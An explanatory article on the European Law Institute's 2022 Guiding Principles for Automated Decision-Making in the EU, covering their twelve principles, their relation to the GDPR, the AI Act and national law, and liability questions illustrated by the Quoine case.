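# Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and the European Law Institute's Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making

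## The 2022 paper, its author and its basic terms

Automated decision-making, or ADM, means using a computer process to produce a result such as a ranking, a recommendation or a decision. A bank might use it to screen loan applications, or a travel site to sort hotels. In May 2022 the European Law Institute (ELI) published twelve principles on how European Union (EU) law should treat such results: when they are valid, whom they bind, who pays if they cause harm, and how much explanation and human control people can expect. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a professor of commercial law in Madrid, set them out in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022).

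### Status and authorship

The ELI is an independent non-profit association of judges, practising lawyers and academics, with its secretariat at the University of Vienna. It drafts recommendations and model rules and hopes that legislators will use them. It cannot make law, so the twelve principles are binding only if a legislature enacts them or, on matters that a contract can settle, the parties agree to them.

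The paper belongs to a series called Innovation Papers, which the ELI started in 2020 as an outlet for its members' ideas. According to *ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, such papers typically fill no more than ten pages, may be tentative and need not rest on comprehensive research. This one is longer, at about twenty pages, and has at least one worked example for every principle except the last. *Call for an ELI Innovation Paper* (2021) invited ideas for the second paper in the series and set out a schedule. The chosen author would have one to two months to write, members would then have a month to comment, and the Council, the institute's governing body, would endorse or reject the result.

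The Council approved the principles on 22 April 2022 in the one-sentence *Council Decision CD 2022/9* (2022). The institute published the paper in May and held a public webinar on 30 May. According to the institute's summary, *ELI Webinar on the ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles* (2022), Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the contract law unit at the European Commission, said at the webinar that the paper would be useful to legislators. He was speaking at a launch event and did not announce any plan to legislate.

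Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell is the only author on the cover, though ELI members contributed comments. The ELI's biography, *Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell*, lists her as author of the 2022 principles and as co-reporter of two later projects, from 2025. Reporters lead the institute's drafting teams. Around the time of publication she was an associate professor (*profesora titular*) at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Curriculum Vitae Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell*; she is now a full professor there. In 2022 she also sat on the ELI's Executive Committee, the seven-member body that runs the institute. The ELI Council unanimously elected her president on 4 March 2025 for a two-year term, according to the institute's *2025 ELI Council Elections* (2025), and she took office that September.

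The paper draws on her earlier expert work. She was a member of the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, and she took the concept of an "operator" from its 2019 report. She has also represented Spain at the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for states to adopt and has dealt with the validity of electronic transactions since the 1990s. Her second principle applies UNCITRAL's approach to automated decisions.

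### The gap in EU law

The EU already had some rules on automation in 2022. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered decisions based solely on automated processing. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 required online platforms to explain how they rank the businesses that sell through them. Three further laws were still proposals: the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the AI Act, and a directive on platform work, which is work found through apps, such as delivery jobs. The first became law later in 2022 and the other two in 2024.

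Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell objected that these rules were scattered, partial and not harmonised. Some applied to one sector, others to one kind of system, such as recommender systems or the software that assigns shifts. Several of the laws referred to "automated means" or algorithmic processes without defining them. She also doubted whether the shared aims of transparency, explainability and human monitoring could be achieved in practice, since compliance might be too costly or unfeasible.

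The kind of legal gap she had in mind appears when a bank's software refuses a limited company's loan application. The company cannot rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the regulation protects only natural persons. The Platform-to-Business Regulation does not help either, because the bank is not acting as an online marketplace. Under the ELI principles, the company has the same standing as any individual applicant.

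### What counts as automated decision-making

Her definition has four elements, which the loan application can illustrate. *Inputs* are what the applicant types in and any data the bank gets from elsewhere. *Objectives* are goals set in advance, such as keeping defaults below a certain rate. *Techniques* are the methods, with or without AI, that use the inputs to meet the objectives. *Outputs* are the results, here an acceptance or a refusal; in other settings they could be a price, a ranking, a prediction or an order to take down a post.

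She based this definition on the one in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which identified AI by a list of techniques in an annex. The legislators later rewrote that definition. Article 3(1) of the adopted Act, which appears in the European Commission's online *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The decisive element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other parts of the Act, but none of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, affects Article 3(1).

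ADM is a wider term than "AI system" because it doesn't require inference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out fixed rules written by people, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a preset formula, and very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. On the Commission's reading, a lender's program that turns down everyone who earns less than three times the monthly instalment is hardly an AI system. It is certainly ADM, though, and the program's simplicity doesn't make the refusal any less serious for the applicant.

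The AI Act's definition of AI is also harder to apply than these examples suggest. An expert system, which draws conclusions from specialist knowledge encoded as rules, can meet the definition, but a program that only executes rules does not. In its guidelines, the Commission mentions logistic regression, a standard statistical method in credit scoring, among the established techniques that certain excluded systems speed up or approximate. It does not settle whether a plain scorecard built with that method counts as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. Someone applying the ELI principles does not need to decide whether a system counts as AI under the Act.

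Her wording is narrower than the Act's in one respect. She requires "pre-defined objectives", whereas an AI system under Article 3(1) may have implicit ones, which can emerge from its training data. The phrase is better read as a leftover from the 2021 proposal. A strict reading could exclude systems with only implicit objectives from ADM, which would defeat her purpose, because she states that the concept includes AI-driven decision-making.

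### Results people rely on, and decisions about them

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell counts a ranking as a decision, although it is not one in the everyday sense. She then distinguishes outputs by their effect on the person dealing with the system.

When a booking site ranks hotels, a traveller reads the list and chooses a room. The ranking does not change anyone's rights against the site, but it can still do harm. If the site has quietly moved up the hotels that pay it the most, the traveller may book a worse room than an honest list would have led to. That harm depends on the traveller's choice. Predictions, ratings and recommendations work the same way, by informing somebody's later decision.

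With the refused loan there is no such intermediate step, because the software's rejection itself denies the applicant the loan. The same goes for a system that closes an account, dismisses a worker, settles a complaint or rejects an insurance claim. These outputs have legal effects for the person or significantly affect their interests, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wants closer legal control over them. The principles as a whole cover both kinds of output, but some matter only for the second kind. For example, a traveller looking at a list of hotels needs to know only the main ranking criteria and does not need a written statement of reasons for the order.

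Credit scores could fit either category. A score is a rating that the bank uses as an input, which suggests the first category, but she lists scoring a person among the outputs of the second. This makes sense if one considers who uses the result. The traveller consults a ranking for their own purposes, whereas someone else uses a credit score to assess the loan applicant.

### Operator, affected person and third party

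The *operator* is whoever uses ADM in a professional or business activity, and it bears most of the duties in the paper. To count as the operator, a party must control the risks connected with the system and benefit from its operation. A bank that licenses scoring software from a specialist firm normally meets both conditions, because it decides which applicants go through the system and what happens to the result, and it earns the interest on the loans. The software firm is a provider, and the principles apply to it only where they expressly mention providers. The test is less helpful when control and benefit are split between parties, for instance if the software firm can change the model remotely at any time. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell does not rank the two criteria, though she accepts that the contracts between the firms can help to show who the operator is.

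Her other examples come from platform law. A marketplace whose ranking of sellers falls under Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation is an operator, and so is a very large platform that recommends content, for which she cited Article 29 of the proposed Digital Services Act. The adopted Act deals with recommender systems in Articles 27 and 38. Article 27 extends the duty to disclose the main parameters from very large platforms to other online platforms, with an exemption for small firms.

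"Operator" has different meanings in the paper and the AI Act. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell equated her operator with the "user" in Article 3(4) of the 2021 proposal. The adopted Article 3(4) calls that party the "deployer", meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority. In Article 3(8) of the Act, "operator" covers the entire supply chain, including providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. A software developer can therefore be an operator under the AI Act without being one in the ELI sense.

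The principles apply to public authorities, so an agency that uses software to calculate benefits is an operator, but stricter rules specific to public bodies take precedence. Purely personal, non-professional use falls outside the principles and the Act's definition of a deployer. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell adds that legislators may find fully automated dispute resolution unacceptable.

The *affected person* is the one who deals with the system, either as the person who receives its decision or as someone who relies on its output. The loan applicant and the traveller both qualify, and so can a company or a large group, such as all the small investors who trust a published rating of investment funds. Consumers keep the additional protection of consumer law.

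She treats the hotel at the bottom of the list as a *third party*, along with the demoted seller and the manufacturer whose product the system never recommends. The label is slightly odd, since the hotel may lose far more from a bad ranking than the traveller does. In her commentary, human oversight serves both affected persons and third parties, but human review of a particular decision starts with a request from an affected person. On a strict reading, a demoted hotel would therefore benefit from oversight but could not demand a review. Her lists are not quite consistent, because "demoted" also appears among the things that can happen to an affected person. A hotel that has a contract with the booking site could reasonably argue that the site has taken a decision about it.

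### The twelve principles

With these terms in place the principles are short enough to fit in a table. Each is a Guiding Principle, or GP.

| GP | Subject | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliance with law | ADM must obey the laws that govern the same decision without automation. |
| 2 | Non-discrimination against ADM | A decision is not invalid merely because a machine made it. |
| 3 | Attribution | The system's decision counts as the operator's decision. |
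| 4 | Disclosure | People must learn that a decision is automated, unless this is obvious, unnecessary or exempt by law. |
| 5 | Traceability | It must be possible to reconstruct how the system reached any decision. |
| 6 | Reasons | A complex or opaque system is no excuse for an arbitrary decision. |
| 7 | Risk of harm | The operator bears the risk of damage that the system causes. |
| 8 | Rights and access to justice | Automation must not block people's rights, and a human route must exist. |
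| 9 | Human oversight | The operator supervises the system in proportion to the risks. |
| 10 | Human review | The operator offers a review by a person for selected significant decisions. |
| 11 | Responsible use | The operator considers the effects on society and uses ADM responsibly. |
| 12 | Risk-based approach | The greater the risk, the more the other principles demand. |

GP2 forbids discrimination against decisions because they are automated. It does not address bias against groups of people, though it may seem to at first.

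GP12 governs how to apply the other principles. The definition of automated decision-making covers both film recommendations and dismissals, which cannot carry the same duties, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell rejects uniform rules as unworkable. Legislators should use risk to decide how far to turn a principle into a binding rule, and operators should use it to decide how much to do in practice. She contrasts a consulting firm that recruits staff by algorithm with a business school that assigns classrooms by algorithm. The firm should check its system regularly, because the system may reproduce old hiring biases and shut people out of jobs. The school can check occasionally and have someone available in case two classes are assigned the same room.

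Grading duties by risk is sensible, but GP12 leaves much to the operator. It contains no categories or thresholds, and no authority checks the operator's assessment. The AI Act also grades duties by risk, but its legislators fixed the main categories in advance. The approach also suits some principles better than others. Oversight can be more or less intensive, and a statement of reasons can be longer or shorter, but attribution has no degrees. The refusal of a loan is either the bank's decision or not, whatever the amount.

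At the top of the scale, automation may not be appropriate at all. According to the European Law Institute, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, pointed out at the May 2022 webinar that the principles may in some cases require a ban on an AI application.

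## When an automated decision is lawful and valid

GP1 requires operators to make their systems comply with the laws that would apply if a person made the decision. Its purpose is to restrict automation where a system cannot follow the law and permit it where the system can, though Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025) admits in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency. A New Dilemma for Contract Law* that the rule may look too obvious to be useful.

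### One law for people and machines

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell illustrates the restriction with debt enforcement. Once a court has issued an enforcement order, a program could find the debtor's bank accounts and transfer the money immediately. But another creditor may have a prior claim to the money, the law may exempt part of it from seizure, and the debtor has a right to challenge the order. Some of these points need a case-by-case assessment that the program cannot make. The operator must then design the program to delay the transfer until the time for objections has run out.

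An operator's own contract terms can have the same effect. Suppose an insurer's app pays travellers automatically when a flight is late, but the policy excludes certain causes of delay. The app can check for a storm using a weather agency's data feed. But if an exclusion depends on an expert's or a court's assessment, the app must not finally settle the claim until the expert or court has made it.

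The permissive side of GP1 matters where legislation doesn't mention automation. A delivery platform may assign work by software without a statute authorising it, provided the system complies with labour law, working hours, collective agreements and the workers' contracts. The EU's crowdfunding regulation mentions automatic investing only once, in a recital that treats it as a form of portfolio management. On Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's reading, a crowdfunding platform that follows the portfolio management rules needs no further permission.

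### GP2 and its origins in e-commerce law

Under GP2, nobody may generally treat an automated decision as invalid or unenforceable "solely on the grounds that it is automated". If a public buyer's software shortlists bidders by the objective criteria in the tender, the shortlist has the same legal effect as one that officials drew up.

The formula comes from UNCITRAL. In the 1990s, people worried that courts might disregard a contract because the parties had made it electronically rather than on paper. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce rules out that ground of invalidity. It rests on functional equivalence, which means that an electronic record has the same legal effect as a paper document if it serves the same purpose. UNCITRAL took the same approach to electronic signatures in 2001 and to electronic transferable records, such as bills of lading, in 2017.

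Article 12 of the UN's 2005 Convention on electronic communications in international contracts comes closest to GP2. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract between a person and an "automated message system", or between two such systems, merely because no human reviewed or intervened in each step. GP2 extends the idea beyond contracts to every kind of automated output, including a dismissal or an authority's decision on a benefit.

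In her 2025 article, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell argues that Article 12 is no longer enough, because in automated contracting the system itself produces the decision, whereas electronic contracting changed only the medium in which people expressed their intentions. She relies on the explanatory note to the Convention, in which UNCITRAL's secretariat assumed that programs were deterministic, so that the parameters people set determine what the system can do. The secretariat recognised that a system able to learn, modify its instructions or set itself new objectives would not fit that assumption. She concludes that the law should expressly recognise the decisions of such systems, as GP2 does and as UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting does for contracts.

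This is a good argument for legal certainty, but it doesn't prove there is a gap. The Convention defines an automated message system broadly enough to include software that learns. The assumption that systems are deterministic appears in the explanatory note, in a comment about who a system's actions are attributed to. Article 12 contains no such limit, so a court could apply it as it stands to a learning system. GP2 also keeps the old formula almost unchanged. It removes one ground of invalidity but doesn't explain how rules on consent, intention or mistake apply when no human took the decision, which is the difficulty she raises.

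### No permit and no prior agreement

Together, GP1 and GP2 mean that an operator who obeys the ordinary law needs neither special authorisation nor the other party's prior agreement to automate. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell draws a parallel with the early days of electronic contracting, which gained full recognition only when its validity stopped depending on such agreements. Automating does not exempt the operator from the ordinary law, so a banking contract remains subject to banking law whether a person or a system concludes it.

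She uses the two principles to resolve doubts about the Digital Services Act. Article 23 of the adopted Act (Article 20 in the proposal she cited) requires online platforms to assess "on a case-by-case basis" whether someone is misusing the service, for instance by repeatedly filing baseless complaints. She sees no objection to using software for this assessment if it weighs all the circumstances the article lists. One of them is the person's intention, which is hard for a program to assess. The adopted text is a little easier to satisfy, because intention counts only where the platform can identify it.

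Legislators can still restrict or ban automation. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, including certain manipulative techniques. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act prevents platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. The proposal contained that rule in Article 17(5), and the adopted version adds that qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Significant decisions may also be subject to human review under GP10.

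A breach of a special duty does not automatically undo the decision. If a bank fails to disclose that its loan process is automated, it may face a penalty, but the decision stands unless the law provides otherwise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell qualified this in 2025 with a hypothetical rule requiring shopping software to let consumers choose the main purchase criteria. A provider that broke the rule could lose its certification. The consumer's lack of control could also be a reason not to treat the purchase as the consumer's own, or to presume a mistake that invalidates it. Regulation and contract law are therefore harder to separate than the 2022 commentary suggests.

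### Responsible use

A system can comply with every applicable law and still do harm. Under GP11, operators should therefore consider its effects on matters such as democratic values, fundamental rights and social cohesion. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell reasons that automation repeats and multiplies whatever a system does, including its mistakes. A responsible operator might, for example, keep its recommender system from using criteria that target vulnerable people.

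Her main example is a delivery platform that cuts a driver's pay by 30% unless the driver beats the previous week's average delivery time by at least 2%. Drivers rush, and accidents increase dramatically. The target also gets harder as drivers meet it. If every driver only just met it each week, the average would fall by 2% a week, from 30 minutes to about ten and a half after a year.

The pay formula is an odd example for a principle that goes beyond legality, because she adds that the proposed platform work directive prohibited such systems. The adopted directive keeps the ban in Article 12(3), which forbids automated systems that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. The formula therefore falls mainly under GP1. GP11 adds more where no such law exists, but it is weak there because it uses "should", while most of the other principles use "shall", and it provides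 no consequence for operators who don't comply.

### What national law adds

GP1 refers operators to the law that already governs the decision and adds no substantive rules of its own. Much of that law is national, so the same program can be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. In the seizure example, Article 607 of Spain's Civil Procedure Act protects wages up to the national minimum wage and part of anything above it. Section 850c of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure sets a different allowance, which rises with the number of dependants, so a program written for Spain would take the wrong amount from a German debtor.

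Rules on form can matter just as much. Under section 623 of the German Civil Code, a dismissal must be in writing, and electronic form does not count. A platform therefore can't dismiss an employed driver in Germany by disabling the driver's account. The platform can't rely on GP2, because the dismissal is invalid for lack of a signed document, and a dismissal by a manager's email would be invalid for the same reason.

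Under Spain's e-commerce law, Law 34/2002, the recognition of electronic contracts depends on the rest of contract law. Article 23 gives these contracts full legal effect if there is consent and the other requirements for validity are met, even if the parties did not agree beforehand to use electronic means. The Civil Code determines what counts as consent. Under its Article 1262, consent in contracts made through automatic devices exists from the moment of acceptance. This rule establishes when the contract is formed, but not whose consent it is when software acts on both sides. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers recognition of electronic contracts insufficient for AI for much the same reason.

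For public authorities, German law reverses GP2's starting point. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. With such a provision, software could set a fixed fee, but it could not decide on its own whether to grant a discretionary permit.

Spain is closer to GP2. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act carried out entirely by electronic means without the direct involvement of a public employee. The article does not itself require a separate statute for each use or exclude discretionary decisions. Its main requirement is that, before using a system, the administration must designate the bodies in charge of its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, as well as the body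 responsible if someone challenges a decision. Both countries' rules are compatible with the ELI principles, because special rules for public bodies take precedence over them.

### Decisions with no human equivalent

GP1 presupposes a comparable human decision, and sometimes there isn't one. Bank employees refused loans long before banks used software to do it, but no staff could have ranked millions of videos separately for each viewer. The closest human activity might be a shop assistant's recommendation, but a platform could follow all the rules for shop assistants and still influence what a whole country watches.

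Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2025 article answers this objection directly, though both contain partial replies. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell accepts that legislators can write rules specifically for algorithms, such as duties of transparency, and under GP11 operators should take the effects of scale into account. In 2025 she also conceded that a strictly human-centred contract law might not handle automated contracting well. These replies are reasonable, but they leave the hard cases to new legislation or to the operator's sense of responsibility, so GP1 works best for decisions that people used to take.

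### The conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR

GP2 allows automation unless a law restricts it. Article 22 of the GDPR starts from the opposite position for decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), describing Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. In that case, a lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

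The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the operator relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

In 2022 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell presented Article 22 mainly as a source of individual rights to object, to be heard and to contest a decision. Its wording gives this reading some support, since it refers to a "right" not to be subject to such decisions. But the EU's data protection authorities had already read it as a general prohibition, and the SCHUFA judgment settled the question in their favour. In her 2025 article, she defends GP2 without discussing that judgment.

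Her general reply is that GP2 applies only "as a general rule", and she writes in her commentary that it can be "limited, exempted, or subject to conditions". Article 22 can be one of those exceptions. GP2 also concerns a decision's legal effect, whereas Article 22 concerns whether data protection law allows the operator to make the decision by automated means. A breach of Article 22 can lead to fines and compensation, but the GDPR does not specify whether the resulting contract or refusal is void.

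This makes the two compatible, but it narrows GP2. For consumer loans, recruitment and many other serious decisions about individuals, a fully automated process is unlawful unless the operator can rely on an exception. GP2's permissive default matters mainly for companies, rankings and minor decisions. The wording of GP1 is also a problem, because it refers only to laws that apply to an equivalent *non-automated* system, and Article 22 is not such a law. An operator who read the two principles without the commentary could easily overlook Article 22.

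In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. (The omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026 is a separate law.) The proposal would have replaced the "right" with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups.

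The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The reform had therefore not changed Article 22 by then, and the Court's reading remained the law. The package could also affect the ELI principles because the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, includes the repeal of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, one of the laws the 2022 paper draws on.

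### Contracts that exclude machines

Automation does not require an agreement, but the parties can make one. They may insist on automation, for example by choosing a smart contract, whose code carries out the terms by itself. They may also make automated acts conditional on a human check, or try to make them harder to undo. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell discusses Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange whose terms made completed orders irreversible. In 2017 its system executed trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled them the next day. The trader who had profited sued for breach of contract, relying on the irreversibility clause, and Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in the trader's favour in 2020. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell reads such clauses as a way to share the risks of automation, but doubts that parties can always exclude the rules on mistake.

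The parties can also prohibit or limit the use of automated systems. She coined the term *intuitu homini* for such contracts, and expects them mostly in creative and intellectual work, such as novels, newspaper columns and music. The term is modelled on *intuitu personae*, which lawyers use for a contract that depends on the personal qualities of a party, as when someone commissions a portrait from a particular painter.

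The harder case is a contract that does not mention AI. A client who pays for an audit report and receives one written by software might feel cheated. Under a firm application of GP2, automation alone does not make the work defective. The auditor's duty of care would shift from doing the work to choosing and supervising the system. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell is less sure about this where the work is creative or requires a professional licence, partly because it is unclear who in the supply chain would need to hold the licence. Some law firms already tell clients when they use generative AI. A client who wants human work would be wise to say so in the contract.

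Consumers are a special case, because a trader could use a similar clause to block software that shops for them. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report for which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell was a co-reporter, opposes this. Its Principle 4 would stop traders from prohibiting digital assistants generally, arbitrarily or without justification, or from treating consumers differently for using them. Traders would have to avoid technical blocks and provide information in machine-readable form. If a website has a button for withdrawing from a purchase, an assistant should be able to use it.

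The European Law Institute allows exceptions. A trader may have good reason to keep assistants out if their requests would overwhelm its website, and legislators may restrict bots that buy up tickets. The interim report also warns against placing unreasonable burdens on small firms, which might otherwise have to adapt their systems to every assistant on the market. In 2025 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell still considered it an open question whether consumers should have a full right to use such assistants.

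## Who is bound by an automated decision and who pays for harm

GP3 deals with whose legal act an automated decision is, and GP7 deals with who bears the loss if something goes wrong. If a health insurer's app questions applicants, calculates their premiums and accepts or rejects them, GP3 makes the insurer a party to the contract with each applicant the app accepts. If a drone delivering a university's campus mail breaks a window, the only issue is who pays, because nobody has concluded a contract or performed any other legal act that could be attributed to someone.

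One decision can raise both questions. If the insurer's app wrongly rejects an applicant who then falls ill without cover, the rejection is the insurer's own act under GP3, but that alone does not mean the insurer must pay for the treatment.

### How GP3 binds the operator

Under GP3, the insurer owes cover on the terms the app accepted, even if no employee saw the application. According to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, this holds even when another firm developed the app or an outside supplier provided some of the data. Neither becomes a party to the insurance contract. They may owe the insurer compensation under their own contracts with it, but this does not affect the policyholder.

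Suppose a software fault makes an insurer's app offer cover for 40 euros a month instead of 400. The fault alone does not release the insurer. To challenge the contract, the insurer must prove that the price resulted from a system failure, inaccurate data or outside interference, and that it had taken due care to prevent this. If it succeeds, the contract may be invalid because of an excusable mistake, but the acceptance is still the insurer's own act.

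National laws differ on when a mistake releases a party from a contract. Spanish courts refuse relief for a mistake that ordinary care would have avoided, which fits the word "excusable". Section 119 of the German Civil Code lets a party escape a contract because of certain mistakes even if it was careless, but section 122 normally requires it to compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. The missing digit might therefore release a careless insurer in Germany but not in Spain.

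An employee who accepts an applicant binds the insurer as its agent. A program cannot be an agent in this sense because it has no legal personality and cannot consent to the role, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of language models. GP3 avoids this problem by linking the output directly to the operator. But under agency law an employee who exceeds their authority does not always bind the employer, and GP3 has no notion of a system exceeding its authority.

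### GP7: control, benefit and fault

GP7 assigns the operator the risk that its system causes harm. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell justifies this with the two elements that define an operator, control and benefit. The university controls the drone system, so it is in the best position to prevent accidents, and having to pay for them gives it a reason to do so. It also benefits from the deliveries, so it is reasonable for it to bear the dangers that come with them. The principle covers harm from a wrong decision, from a system's failure to decide at all, and from a system that works exactly as intended.

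Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell drew on two earlier texts. One was a 2019 report by the European Commission's expert group, which distinguished the "frontend operator", who decides to use a technology and benefits from it, from the "backend operator", who continuously shapes its features and provides essential support. If a system had both, the group wanted the one with more control over the risks to be strictly liable. This rule would help decide whether a university or its supplier is liable for harm caused by drones whose software the supplier updates remotely. The commentary on Guiding Principle 7 mentions both kinds of operator but does not adopt the group's rule.

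The other text is a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, from which she took the distinction between strict and fault-based liability. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault.

This split weakens GP7 considerably. If the mail system is not on the high-risk list, and the university has chosen and supervised it properly, the owner of the broken window gets nothing from the university and so bears the risk that GP7 appears to put on the operator. Much depends on who has to prove fault. The Parliament's proposal presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise, and under the commentary on GP3 the operator also has to prove a malfunction that would excuse it from liability. A similar presumption would preserve much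 of GP7's effect, but GP7 doesn't contain one.

Others besides the operator may be liable, and the operator may be liable on several grounds. In one of her examples, a firm makes, sells and runs a smart home system. On a very rainy day the system opens the shutters, extends the sunshades and turns the garden sprinklers to full power, and water gets into the house. The firm may be liable as operator, as manufacturer of a defective product and under its contract with the customer. Each claim has its own conditions and remedies, and GP7 leaves the other claims intact.

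### What EU and national law provide

The EU has not enacted a general liability rule for operators. In September 2022, four months after the ELI paper, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it was withdrawing the proposal.

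The law that did pass, the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable without fault if a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys data. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a point the 2022 paper had left open. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

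Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to property they use exclusively for professional purposes. Someone who lost a job or a loan because of faulty software therefore can't claim for that financial loss under the directive. If a defective drone breaks a bedroom window, the window's owner can claim from the manufacturer. The university is normally not a manufacturer, though it could become one by substantially modifying the drones.

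Claims against operators therefore depend mainly on national law. Article 1902 of Spain's Civil Code obliges anyone who negligently causes damage to repair it, which can include financial loss. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, so a claim for purely financial loss usually needs another basis, such as a contract. An individual can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if the operator infringed data protection law. In an ordinary fault claim, the injured person generally has to prove negligence in the use of a system they cannot inspect, which may be impossible without a record of what the system did.

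National law is sometimes stricter than GP7. Section 33 of Germany's Aviation Act makes the keeper of an aircraft liable for accidents even without fault, and drones used professionally count as aircraft, so a German university would have to pay for the window however careful it had been.

### Quoine: two traders and a platform

GP3 works best when one party is the operator and the other is the person affected. In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), however, both sides of the thirteen disputed trades were automated, and the cryptocurrency exchange itself ran the system that placed the buy orders.

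Quoine did around 98% of the market-making on its own exchange, using software that continuously offered to buy and sell so that customers could always trade. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, which stopped placing new orders. As the existing orders ran out, the exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether on their accounts at the best price available.

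That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software had too few market prices to work from, so it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

The majority held that Quoine had no right to do so and had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the borrowers had been mistaken about the price. The majority found that their mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades, and that B2C2 had neither known of the mistake nor set out to exploit it. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always led to the same output, so the judges examined what B2C2's programmer had known up to the moment of the trades. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep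 the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. In his view, any human trader would have recognised the trades as a fundamental error, and B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine set the trades aside, since the error was easy to correct and no third party's interests prevented it.

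GP3 is easy to apply to the sell orders, which were B2C2's own acts because it controlled its trading software and profited from it. GP3 is harder to apply to the buy orders, which Quoine's system placed. Quoine controlled that system and the purchases protected its loans, so it was the operator under the test of control and benefit, and GP3 would make it the buyer. But the court held that the contracts were between B2C2 and the two borrowers, and that Quoine merely provided the platform.

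One way to reconcile the two is to separate the decision to close the borrowers' positions from the purchases that followed. The decision is then attributed to Quoine as the lender, and the purchases to the borrowers, because the system bought on their behalf. This is plausible, but it relies on contract and agency law. GP3 has no rule for an operator whose system acts for someone else.

Under GP7, it is clearer that Quoine should bear the loss, because the trouble began with its failure to update its own software. The judgment had much the same practical effect, since Quoine had already returned the borrowers' bitcoin and now owed B2C2 damages, which the court had yet to assess.

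### The UN Model Law

UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting applies only to contracts, but it deals with platforms more directly. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who gained from the action and what is usual in the trade. That person need not be the system's operator, which may be a platform offering the system as a service. This approach makes it easier to treat Quoine's borrowers as the buyers.

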